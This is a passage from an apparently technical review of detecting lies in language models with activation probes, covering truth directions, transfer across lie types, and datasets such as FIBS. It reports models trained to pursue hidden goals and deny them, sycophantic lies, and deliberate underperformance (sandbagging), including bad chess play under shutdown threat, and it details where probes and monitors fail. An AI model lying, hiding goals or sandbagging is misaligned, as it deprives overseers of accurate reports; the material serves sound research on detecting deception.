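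"I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model does know. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a second detector to look for knowledge instead of dishonesty. They used 60 general questions that Llama could answer and 60 unanswerable ones about private, unrecorded details of real places. They put every question in the denied-knowledge dataset's format and paired it with the same two denials, which they wrote themselves. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the answerable and unanswerable questions. Since the replies are identical for both groups, their wording can't produce this difference.

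This method again compares activations with two prototypes, and none of its examples is a lie the model chose to tell. On identical sentences, it scored clearly above the random range on Llama and Mistral and narrowly above it on Qwen. It did not exceed that range on Gemma, although 34 lies are too few to be conclusive. It also beat the instruction-pair probe on Mistral, while the two were level on Llama.

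The direction may still reflect differences between the questions. A classifier reading only their text could tell answerable from unanswerable ones 95% of the time. When Al Zami and colleagues wrote more closely matched pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86%, but the direction barely changed (a cosine similarity of 0.99). However, the honest denials in Liars' Bench are about questions that have answers the model doesn't know, not questions nobody can answer. The results are consistent with the direction measuring the model's knowledge, but they don't prove it.

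Even a perfect measure of knowledge would not be a general lie detector, because a model that deliberately names the wrong capital of France knows the answer, as does a model that names the right one. On Gemma's instructed lies, the knowledge direction did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.277.

Adding its score to that of the extended characters raised transfer from 0.810 to 0.841 on Mistral and from 0.453 to 0.514 on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.921 to 0.860 on Gemma and hardly changed it on Llama. Al Zami and colleagues also tested the detectors on eight datasets from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition. The combined detector averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30, and the extended characters alone averaged 0.705. An instruction-pair probe at the same layer averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth.

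### Resemblance in wording, role or topic

Any similarity-based detector can fail in the way the character directions did, because an answer can resemble known lies without being a lie. Among the ten new characters, for example, all four deceptive ones deny knowledge, but only three of the six honest ones do. If a coordinate is 1 for denials and 0 for other replies, the deceptive group averages 1 and the honest group 0.5, so the difference between the groups points partly towards denial. Including sincere denials in the honest group reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

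A later experiment fits this explanation. Al Zami and colleagues expanded the set from 30 questions to 150, which lowered the extended direction's AUROC on denied knowledge by 0.134. Most of the drop came from questions where an honest character truthfully says "I don't know". Those answers probably made denial a weaker sign of dishonesty. That is desirable in a detector, but it lowered the benchmark score, which had depended on that sign.

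A detector can also respond to the role a model is playing. Al Zami and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along the extended direction while it answered 27 role-play scenarios, each of which gave the model an awkward fact and a reason to hide it. Llama's disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20, while pushing along two random directions had no clear effect. The altered answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner of speaking, so a detector might score an honest answer in that manner as a lie.

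Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a similar ambiguity in a game where a model has to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value is always the value the model should report, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish the two values. On a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. The equivalent for role-played characters would be to record a spin doctor telling the truth and an archivist lying, so that role no longer always matches honesty.

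Topic can mislead a detector even when the model being tested was trained to lie. The knowledge direction scored 0.943 on one of the soft-trigger models in Liars' Bench, whose trigger is a certain kind of greeting. But it scored almost as high, 0.937, when Al Zami and colleagues ran the same transcripts through the original Llama, which hadn't been trained to respond to the trigger. The trigger was visible in the text, so the detector could score well without picking up any sign of the fine-tuned model's dishonesty.

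### Few lies caught at a strict cutoff

When Al Zami and colleagues set each cutoff to flag 1% of a dataset's own honest answers, the detectors caught these shares of the lies, averaged over each model's datasets:

| Detector | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 32% | 2% | 13% | 28% |
| Original characters | 34% | 2% | 13% | 8% |
| Extended characters | 47% | 2% | 14% | 43% |
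| Knowledge direction | 21% | 2% | 21% | 7% |
| Original characters plus knowledge | 32% | 2% | 22% | 24% |
| Extended characters plus knowledge | 38% | 3% | 23% | 30% |

The best result, 47%, came from a detector with an average AUROC of 0.899. Allowing it to flag 10% of honest answers raised its result to 77% on Llama but only to 14% on Qwen.

The detector may miss some lies because they take up only a short part of a longer answer, and averaging over every token lowers the answer's score. Al Zami and colleagues used the score of the highest-scoring token instead. With the cutoff set on ordinary instructions, this raised the share of lies caught on Llama from 41% to 55%.

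## Whether different kinds of falsehood share a direction

A linear probe or similarity-based detector trained on known lies can recognise a new type only if the same feature of the activations separates both the old and the new lies from honest answers. Language models have directions in their activations that separate several kinds of falsehood from true statements. But training on one kind often produces a direction that fails on others, and researchers usually can't tell from the training data alone which directions will transfer.

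### What both kinds of detector need

Let $\delta_{\text{old}}$ be the average lie minus the average honest answer in the training data, and $\delta_{\text{new}}$ the same difference for the new type. A linear probe scores the new lies higher on average when

$$w^\top\delta_{\text{new}} > 0$$

A nearest-prototype detector with a linear metric $M$ has the direction $2M\delta_{\text{old}}$, so it needs

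$$\delta_{\text{old}}^\top M\,\delta_{\text{new}} > 0$$

A linear detector gives new lies and new honest answers the same average score if its direction is orthogonal to the difference between their mean activations. Nearest-neighbour matching doesn't use a single direction, but it still works only if new lies are closer to old lies than to old honest answers. Novelty detection doesn't depend on new lies resembling old ones, but it also flags harmless novelties.

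Falsehood can't be the feature that all kinds of deception share, since Berger found that some models can mislead with statements that aren't false. Most of the research is therefore on the narrower question of whether different kinds of false statements share a direction.

### Negated statements

Early evidence was discouraging. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes, which are small neural networks, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA 30B. On scientific facts, a subject left out of training, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53% to 60%.

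Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. One, $t_G$, separates true from false in any statement. The other, $t_P$, reverses when the statement contains a negation. Roughly, the activation is

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The difference between true and false is then $2(t_G+t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. If a difference-of-means probe learns the first and meets the second, the gap between its average scores for true and false is

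$$4(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P) = 4\big(\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2\big)$$

The probe inverts whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$, just as pooling two types of lie cancelled guarded wording in the earlier example. Bürger and colleagues used this account to build a classifier that was about 94% accurate, both on factual statements and on lies that models told in 52 realistic scenarios.

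The relative strength of the two directions varies by layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 9%. In these early layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The two directions were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. In deeper layers, $t_G$ dominated and the probe transferred well to negated statements. A detector that reads an early layer could therefore rank true and false negated statements in reverse, even when a deeper layer of the same model has a more general direction.

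Counting, like negation, is an obstacle. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Once the list had three or more cities, probes trained on simple facts did badly, and even probes trained on lists of five reached an AUROC of only about 0.75. The model may have no clear linear representation of truth for such statements that a detector could use.

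### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on each of their five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and tested them on the others. They also tested three existing deception datasets and two new ones, one of sycophantic lies and one they call expectation-inverted. On Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other kinds and on some of the existing deception datasets, but scored only about 0.55 on the two new ones.

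In the expectation-inverted data, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so the user expects falsehoods. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it violates that expectation. With these labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked only expectations would score near 1. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing the labels would be expected to cause this inversion, so the result is weak evidence about lies in the usual sense of assertions that the model represents as false.

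The failure on sycophantic lies is harder to dismiss. Ying and colleagues paired each lie with an honest answer to the same question from a user with the same biography. Llama gives the answer the user favours in both cases, but this contradicts its earlier answer only in the lie. A probe therefore can't succeed by detecting agreement with the user. Some of the lies may still be changes of mind, since the biographies describe experts and Llama switched more often when it was less confident. However, the results were similar when the data included only questions that Llama had originally answered correctly, or only answers it had given with a probability above 50%.

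Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. On each dataset, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They conclude that the model has general truth directions that training on one type fails to find.

Good performance after joint training doesn't establish that the types share a feature, though. Suppose each type $i$ has its own probe direction $w_i$, which is useless on every other type, so that $w_i^\top\delta_j = 0$ when $i \neq j$. Adding the directions together gives

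$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^\top\delta_j = w_j^\top\delta_j > 0$$

for every type in training. The combined probe works on all of them, although they have nothing in common, and it would still be useless on a new type. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared feature, because there the test type was absent from training.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a pattern close to this example. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets of general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The wrong answers were ordinary mistakes rather than lies. Performance dropped substantially when they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. Training on all seven worked nearly as well as training on the target dataset alone, but so did adding the seven separate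 probes together. Even the best combination of the other six probes, found using labels from the target dataset, did worse than a probe trained on the target, so the direction for the seventh task wasn't a combination of the other six.

### Comparing directions by their scores

Researchers often compare two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes in the experiments by Azizian and colleagues had a cosine below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports no cosine above 0.31 between the correctness directions for three tasks in any of five models.

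A low cosine between two probes is weak evidence that they will fail on each other's data. Ying and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.99 when they trained a probe on definitional truths and tested it on empirical ones, even though the plain cosine between most of their probes was close to zero. The activations they used have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions affect the cosine but hardly affect the probe's scores.

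Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this with the covariance of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The whole expression is therefore the ordinary correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same answers. (Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance instead, because it compares activations, whereas this formula compares probe directions.)

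The plain cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine can have opposite signs. Take the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3), and suppose the data's two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the first coordinate accounts for most of the variance in both probes' outputs.

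For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each, measured the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset, and computed the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explained why the line fits so well. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes of the target data, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores are Gaussian, the classes are equally common and the target data can be separated almost perfectly, then

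$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

The cosine and the AUROC both flatten as $s$ grows, so the relationship between them is nearly linear, with AUROC close to $0.5 + 0.56\cos_\Sigma$ except near the ends. At $s = 1$, for example, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. In experiments on three models and 24 datasets, including some about gender and sentiment, $R^2$ was at least 0.93 in every condition. It fell to 0.79 when the target probe was a difference of means, so a plain prototype detector is a poorer reference.

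The close fit is partly expected. When a target probe separates its classes almost perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels, so the Mahalanobis cosine is close to the correlation between the first probe's scores and the correct labels. That correlation is itself a measure of how well the first probe works. Computing the cosine also requires labelled answers of the target type to train the target probe. Someone with those labels could test the first probe directly, so the cosine is useful for explaining a failure but can't predict one on a type of lie that nobody has labelled.

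Natarajan and colleagues similarly compared probes by correlating their scores over all the evaluation data. The probes for their sixteen kinds of deception formed a few clusters. In the cluster that included evasion, exaggeration and white lies, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. They suggest that the probes rely on a small number of directions for deceptive intent. But all the probes were trained on instructions to deceive that differed mainly in the kind of deception requested, so some of the agreement may come from the training method.

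*Rift* (2026) reports strong transfer between instructed lies as well. A probe trained only on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between role-played lies and a bluffing game. The reason for lying is almost the same across these languages and games, since the model is prompted to lie each time. Sycophantic lies are a harder test because the model tells them without being instructed to say anything false.

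### Removing shared directions

To find out how widely truth directions are shared, Ying and colleagues removed some of them and checked what remained. They first trained a probe on all the datasets, then deleted its direction from every activation. For a probe direction $v$ of length 1, this means replacing $x$ with

$$x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

They trained another probe on the altered activations and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across the datasets.

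After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, they trained new probes on each dataset separately. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but mostly near chance on the others. The activations therefore contain information specific to each type of falsehood, as well as any that the types share. Training on one type doesn't discourage a probe from using the type-specific information, because that information improves accuracy on the training data.

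In another experiment, Ying and colleagues altered the activations so that linear probes could no longer predict truth for one of the five kinds. Probes for the other kinds remained accurate on their own data, but some no longer worked on each other's data. If erasing logical truth breaks the transfer between two other kinds, the feature those two shared must have been partly a feature of logical truth too. A mathematical model fitted to all these results gave the most weight to features shared by three to six datasets. This suggests that the kinds have overlapping sets of features, so a new type of lie may share a direction with some familiar types but not others.

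Ying and colleagues added different truth directions to Llama-3.1-8B's computation while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one dataset slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, but the general direction, which works across all the datasets, unexpectedly reduced it slightly. They suggest that the general direction might be a sum of specific ones, as in the joint-training example. However, the general direction also included information about sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy harmed factual answers even more, so other explanations are possible.

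Further training can change how much different kinds of falsehood share a direction. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were made from. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. Training a model to be a better assistant may therefore make its sycophantic lies harder to detect with such probes. Even on the base models, though, the transfer was too weak for reliable detection.

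### Selecting components that transfer

Even when a useful direction exists, training still has to find it. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, all linear, that differ mainly in their training data. This data determines how well each probe separates truth or deception from features that merely accompany it. Yoo and Skapars kept the training data the same and changed which parts of the activations the probe could use.

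The training data were 231 role-played answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 172 of them deceptive. Probes that used only the top 100 principal components of the activations for these answers, and were trained on labelled answers from each target, had AUROCs from 0.869 to 0.950, so those components contained enough information to detect the lies. But the probe trained on the role-played answers, using the full activations, transferred fairly well only to answers in which the simulated trader had to confirm a cover-up. It did worse on the trader's initial report and on sandbagging.

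Yoo and Skapars then searched for components that would transfer. Starting with none, they added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled target answers, refitted the probe's weights on role-play, and repeated this until no addition raised the AUROC by more than 0.001. They selected 8 to 15 components on average. On held-out target answers, this raised the two weaker scores nearly to those of probes trained on the targets.

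They also tried two simpler ways of choosing components:

- Taking those with the largest weights in a role-play probe did no better than using the full activations.
- Taking those with the largest weights in a target probe worked well on the initial report but did worse than guessing on sandbagging.

The second result makes sense because the final weights still come from the role-play data. A component can separate lies from honest answers very well on both datasets and still hurt detection if lies score high on it in one dataset and low in the other.

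The successful search is weaker evidence of a general deception feature than it seems. If the relation between role-play and the target were random, about half of the 100 components would still have the same sign in both. A search with target labels could find the useful ones among them. Those components would also work on held-out answers from the same target, because the chance match in sign would hold across the whole dataset.

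The chosen components support this doubt. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, the sets for the trader's report and the trader's confirmation had no components in common, although both come from the same scenario. Five components appeared in two sets and none in all three. Random sets of the same sizes would have about four overlaps between pairs. The small overlap makes it hard to argue that the search found the same feature each time, but it doesn't rule out a shared feature, because different components can carry similar information in the target data.

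A method that uses no target labels gives better evidence. For each component, Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with low ratings for surface cues. The highest rating it gave was 6 out of 10, and they kept the 19 components that received a 6 in two separate runs.

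| Components used | Trader's report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Share of the gap closed by descriptions | 78% | 25% |

The 19 components also did better than both the 19 with the most variance and the 81 that were left out. A comparison with many random sets of 19 would show how often chance produces a similar improvement. The components' descriptions are fairly specific. One highly rated component contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and another responds to hedging and defensive public-relations language. Honest people also deny accusations and hedge, but such language is common in lies about misconduct, which may be why the method worked better on the trader's report than on sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs badly.

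### The same choice in a learned metric

Neither Ying and colleagues nor Yoo and Skapars trained a metric. What their results imply for metric learning is therefore an inference, but the formulas make it a fairly direct one. Suppose a metric gives each principal component $j$ its own weight $m_j \geq 0$. The nearest-prototype detector then has the direction

$$w_j = 2m_j\,\delta_{\text{old},j}$$

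Setting $m_j$ to zero drops a component, and a positive value keeps it with the sign it had in the training data. Learning such a metric therefore selects components, but with weights instead of a yes-or-no choice. A metric that also mixes components can produce any direction along which the average training lie scores higher than the average honest answer. If one of these directions transfers, training still has to find a metric that produces it.

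The training loss may not prefer it. In the guardedness example, training lies differ from honest answers by 1 on the deception coordinate and by 3 on the guardedness coordinate. In the new type, the differences are 1 and −3. The new lies rank above the honest answers only if

$$m_1 - 9m_2 > 0$$

so deception needs more than nine times the weight of guardedness. With tight clusters and a margin of 0.2, the triplet loss reaches zero on the training data as soon as

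$$m_1 + 9m_2 \geq 0.2$$

A metric that uses only deception and one that uses only guardedness can both satisfy the margin with zero loss, but the first works on the new type and the second inverts. Ordinary distance, with both weights at 1, also has zero loss and inverts, so training that starts there would change nothing. A penalty on the total weight makes the problem worse, because guardedness can satisfy the margin with a ninth of the weight that deception needs.

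A non-linear embedding can combine the coordinates in more ways, but it must still learn which combination to use from the same labels. Better transfer therefore requires more information. Training examples in which guarded wording no longer correlates with deception would provide it, if someone knew which misleading features to vary.

A researcher could also rely on descriptions of the components to choose which ones a metric may use, then train the metric on the labelled lies as usual. Any errors the describing model makes would carry over to the metric, and the sandbagging result suggests that they could be large.

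A researcher can also fix the direction in advance, as Al Zami and colleagues did with their honest and deceptive characters. This prevents the probe from picking up features that happen to accompany lying in one dataset. But a single misleading dataset can still reverse the direction's sign, and the detector then ranks honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones wherever the original sign would have worked.

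Changing the prompt may bring different kinds of falsehood closer together in the model's activations. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, which they had not done without the question. The probes still failed on statements that required counting. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) describes a similar improvement on long conversations when they ended with a fixed request for the model to think about truths and lies. Such prompts don't always help when the model itself lies. For example, Moustafa and colleagues used a follow-up question, but their probe still inverted on denied knowledge.

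Labelled answers of the new type address the problem most directly, and choosing among existing directions may take fewer of them than fitting thousands of new weights. It is still unclear how few would be enough. Yoo and Skapars used four-fifths of each target dataset to choose components, or about 98 answers for the smallest and 497 for the largest. Most few-shot image tests use far fewer examples, with one or five per class.

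## What happens when the training data covers many kinds of lie

Training a detector on many kinds of lie should make it less likely to rely on clues that accompany only one of them. Two large studies from 2026 tested this and got very different results. In one, models fine-tuned on half of the lie types barely improved on the other half. In the other, probes trained on 28 groups of examples detected several kinds of lie quite unlike their training data. But on some of those lies, asking the model whether it had been truthful worked about as well as any probe, so the variety of the training data may not explain the success.

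### Training on half of the lie types

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of language models in 12 settings. In one setting, a model playing a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked plainly. In another, a model solving chess puzzles picks a worse move after being told that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high. In a third, the model sees examples in which a star marks the right option, and then the star is placed beside a wrong one. If the model picks the starred option and justifies it without mentioning the star, the justification counts as a lie.

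They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read one of their own conversations and answer a follow-up question, such as "Did you lie?", with a single letter. This detector is a trained self-report, not a probe, which would leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its activations, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

Training on about 5,000 examples raised the AUROC on the lie types in the training data from 0.60 to 0.95. The AUROC on types left out of training stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same question without fine-tuning. Longer training didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples. Combining several types in the training data didn't improve transfer either.

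Detection did transfer between a few pairs of lie types. Training on one form of sycophancy helped detect other forms. Training on false denials of ability in tasks involving ASCII (plain text characters) helped detect deliberately bad chess play, but training on other types of lie was almost useless for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Training on factual lies didn't help detect lies in role-play, although both sets of scenarios came from the MASK benchmark. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories did.

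### Three explanations, and how far labels can explain the failure

Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor transfer. One is that the process that writes the model's justification may have no information about the star's influence on the answer. In that case, the model isn't hiding anything and can't learn to report the influence. Even detectors trained on this type missed some cases. A probe might do better, because activations could contain traces of the influence that the model can't report, but the study didn't examine activations.

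Smith and colleagues had already raised the other two as doubts about such labels. A model that sycophantically switches to the user's view may be doing so by reflex, and a model playing a publicist may sincerely hold the publicist's view. In both cases the deception label would be wrong, and a detector trained on it would learn to recognise agreement or role-play.

The labels were difficult to get right. Hopkins and colleagues first labeled answers by whether they contradicted what the model had said without pressure, then had GPT-5 review the labels using the correct answers and other background information. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it thinks it wrote it.

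Random errors in the final labels can't easily explain the gap, though. If a share $\varepsilon$ of each class has the wrong label, and the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will appear to have

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)(A-0.5)$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score $1-\varepsilon$. The fine-tuned models scored 0.95 on familiar types, so no more than about 5% of the labels for those types can be wrong at random. A perfect detector would score 0.75 on the other types only if 25% of their labels were wrong.

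Systematic labeling errors are a better explanation. For instance, if the labels are wrong whenever a model plays a role, a detector can learn that pattern, score well on familiar types of lie, and fail on types where the pattern doesn't hold.

### A dataset in which the transcript exposes the lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided most of these labelling problems by limiting FIBS to falsehoods that the transcript itself exposes. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or format. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

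About three quarters of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply is yes or no, and the label applies to this reply:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| true | yes | honest |
| true | no | lie |
| false | yes | lie |
| false | no | honest |

This design removes two misleading clues. If the four combinations are equally common, lies and honest replies are each half "yes" and half "no". False first answers are also equally common in both classes. The difference between the class averages is therefore zero along any direction that tracks only the word or only the first answer. A linear probe, or a detector with one prototype per class, has to use a feature that responds to the combination, and the model must already have computed that feature.

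Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four designs of probe, all reading six layers spread across the model:

- The linear probe averages the outputs of six ordinary linear probes, one per layer.
- A second design replaces each of these with a small neural network.
- The covariance probe also uses how activations vary together across the tokens.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across both tokens and layers.

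On Qwen 3.6 27B, the linear probe has 30,726 trained parameters and the other three have 4.0 to 7.9 million. None of the four compares activations with stored examples or prototypes, so their results don't show whether similarity-based detectors would benefit from the same data.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't expose

The probes did well on political falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, and another model judged whether each answer was false. All four probes separated clearly false answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test was easier because it left out answers the judge was unsure about. The false answers also often repeat an official position, so their wording may have helped the probes. And the judge assessed whether answers were false, which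 is weaker evidence of lying than a direct check of what the model believes.

Another test did include such a check. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it an "answer key" that either agreed with or contradicted that answer. The axial probe scored close to 1 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. The answer key resembles the starred options that caused trouble for the fine-tuned detectors, but one version of the follow-up question mentioned the key directly, asking whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

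The probes also performed well at monitoring AI agents, where they generally matched or beat language models that read transcripts of the agents' actions.

The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen 3.6 27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Without access to the model's written reasoning, the probes had to separate false denials of the model's own goal from true denials of goals it didn't have. The last column below gives the AUROC of a simple self-report, scored as the log-probability of "no" minus that of "yes" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

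| Hidden behaviour | Linear probe | Axial probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fails on purpose at maths in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
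| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Recommends one cloud computing company | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The axial probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. Its median was almost the same as that of the linear probe, which has about 1/250 as many parameters, and the other two designs had medians of 0.89 and 0.90. On FIBS transcripts held back from training, with a larger Qwen model, the axial probe scored 0.998 and the separate linear probes averaged 0.925. The extra parameters therefore helped much more with familiar lies than with hidden goals, although the axial and covariance probes consistently beat the two simpler designs on the answer-key test.

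The self-report uses nothing learned from FIBS, yet its median matches that of the best probe. It can work even if the model always answers "yes" when asked whether it was truthful, because AUROC measures only ranking. If the probability of "yes" is 0.99 after honest answers and 0.95 after lies, the ranking is perfect. The results on hidden goals therefore don't show that the probes learned something general from training on varied lies. The model may already have contained information about whether it was lying, which a direct question could elicit.

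Detectors with high AUROCs still missed many lies. With a cutoff that flagged at most 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the self-report caught 39%.

### What the probes may be responding to

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the cloud-computing model so that its goal depends on one line of the prompt. If the line describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies having this goal. If it describes the user as a free customer, the model behaves like the original Qwen. The axial probe separated the model's denials of this goal from its other denials with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers but only 0.745 for free customers, where the denial is arguably true. At the cutoff for enterprise customers, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers. This is encouraging because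 a probe that responded only to the wording of a denial should have treated both cases alike.

The probe's poor score on the maths model could mean that the model doesn't represent its goal while denying it. When the previous turn contained an example of the model failing on purpose, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe works once the model has the relevant belief. However, the example also puts evidence of the lie into the transcript, which makes the test more like the probe's training data, so either change could explain the improvement.

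### The same trained models looked much harder in an earlier study

Cooney and colleagues had obtained much weaker results on such models. They tested 13, built on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and compared the results with those for models prompted to lie. Their detectors included the instruction-pair probe and the Did-You-Lie probe, which uses the activations where the model answers a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" For a third detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the conversation and classified the probabilities of its replies.

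| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

When prompts rather than fine-tuning produced the gender-related behaviour, the Did-You-Lie probe's score recovered to between 0.90 and 0.93. The other two detectors still did badly. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have caused much of the Did-You-Lie probe's trouble, while the behaviour itself seems to have been the problem for the other two.

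Model size can't explain why the FIBS probes did better, since seven of their eight test models came from this study. Probe size can't explain it either, because the FIBS linear probe had nearly the same median AUROC as the axial one. The two studies used different test questions, so comparing 0.75 with 0.91 makes any improvement look more certain than it is. The remaining differences include the training data, the number of layers and how the probes use the follow-up question.

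The earlier study used narrower training data. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on answers about which country a city is in. But when Cooney and colleagues used the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues for the instruction-pair probe, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Those instructions vary the kind of dishonesty but keep the same short factual statements, so they are much less varied than FIBS.

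### Putting every lie in the same format

Asking a fixed follow-up question gives very different conversations the same ending, which can matter because many probes read only the last token. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* found that linear probes trained on single true and false statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but badly to conversations that continued with small talk after it. When the researchers ended every conversation, in both training and test data, with a request to consider whether it contained truths or lies, transfer improved greatly on both of the 8-billion-parameter models they tested.

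A request to count the letters in the conversation also helped, though less. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving all the conversations the same ending, and the rest from asking about truth. The experiment used ready-made falsehoods rather than lies the models chose to tell. The probes also relied on subtracting the average activation for each format and topic, which can't be done for a single new conversation unless that average has already been estimated.

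The FIBS probes can correct for the context without such an average. Hollinsworth and colleagues write both possible replies to the follow-up question into the transcript, score each one, and subtract:

$$s_{\text{contrast}} = s(\text{conversation} + \text{"Yes"}) - s(\text{conversation} + \text{"No"})$$

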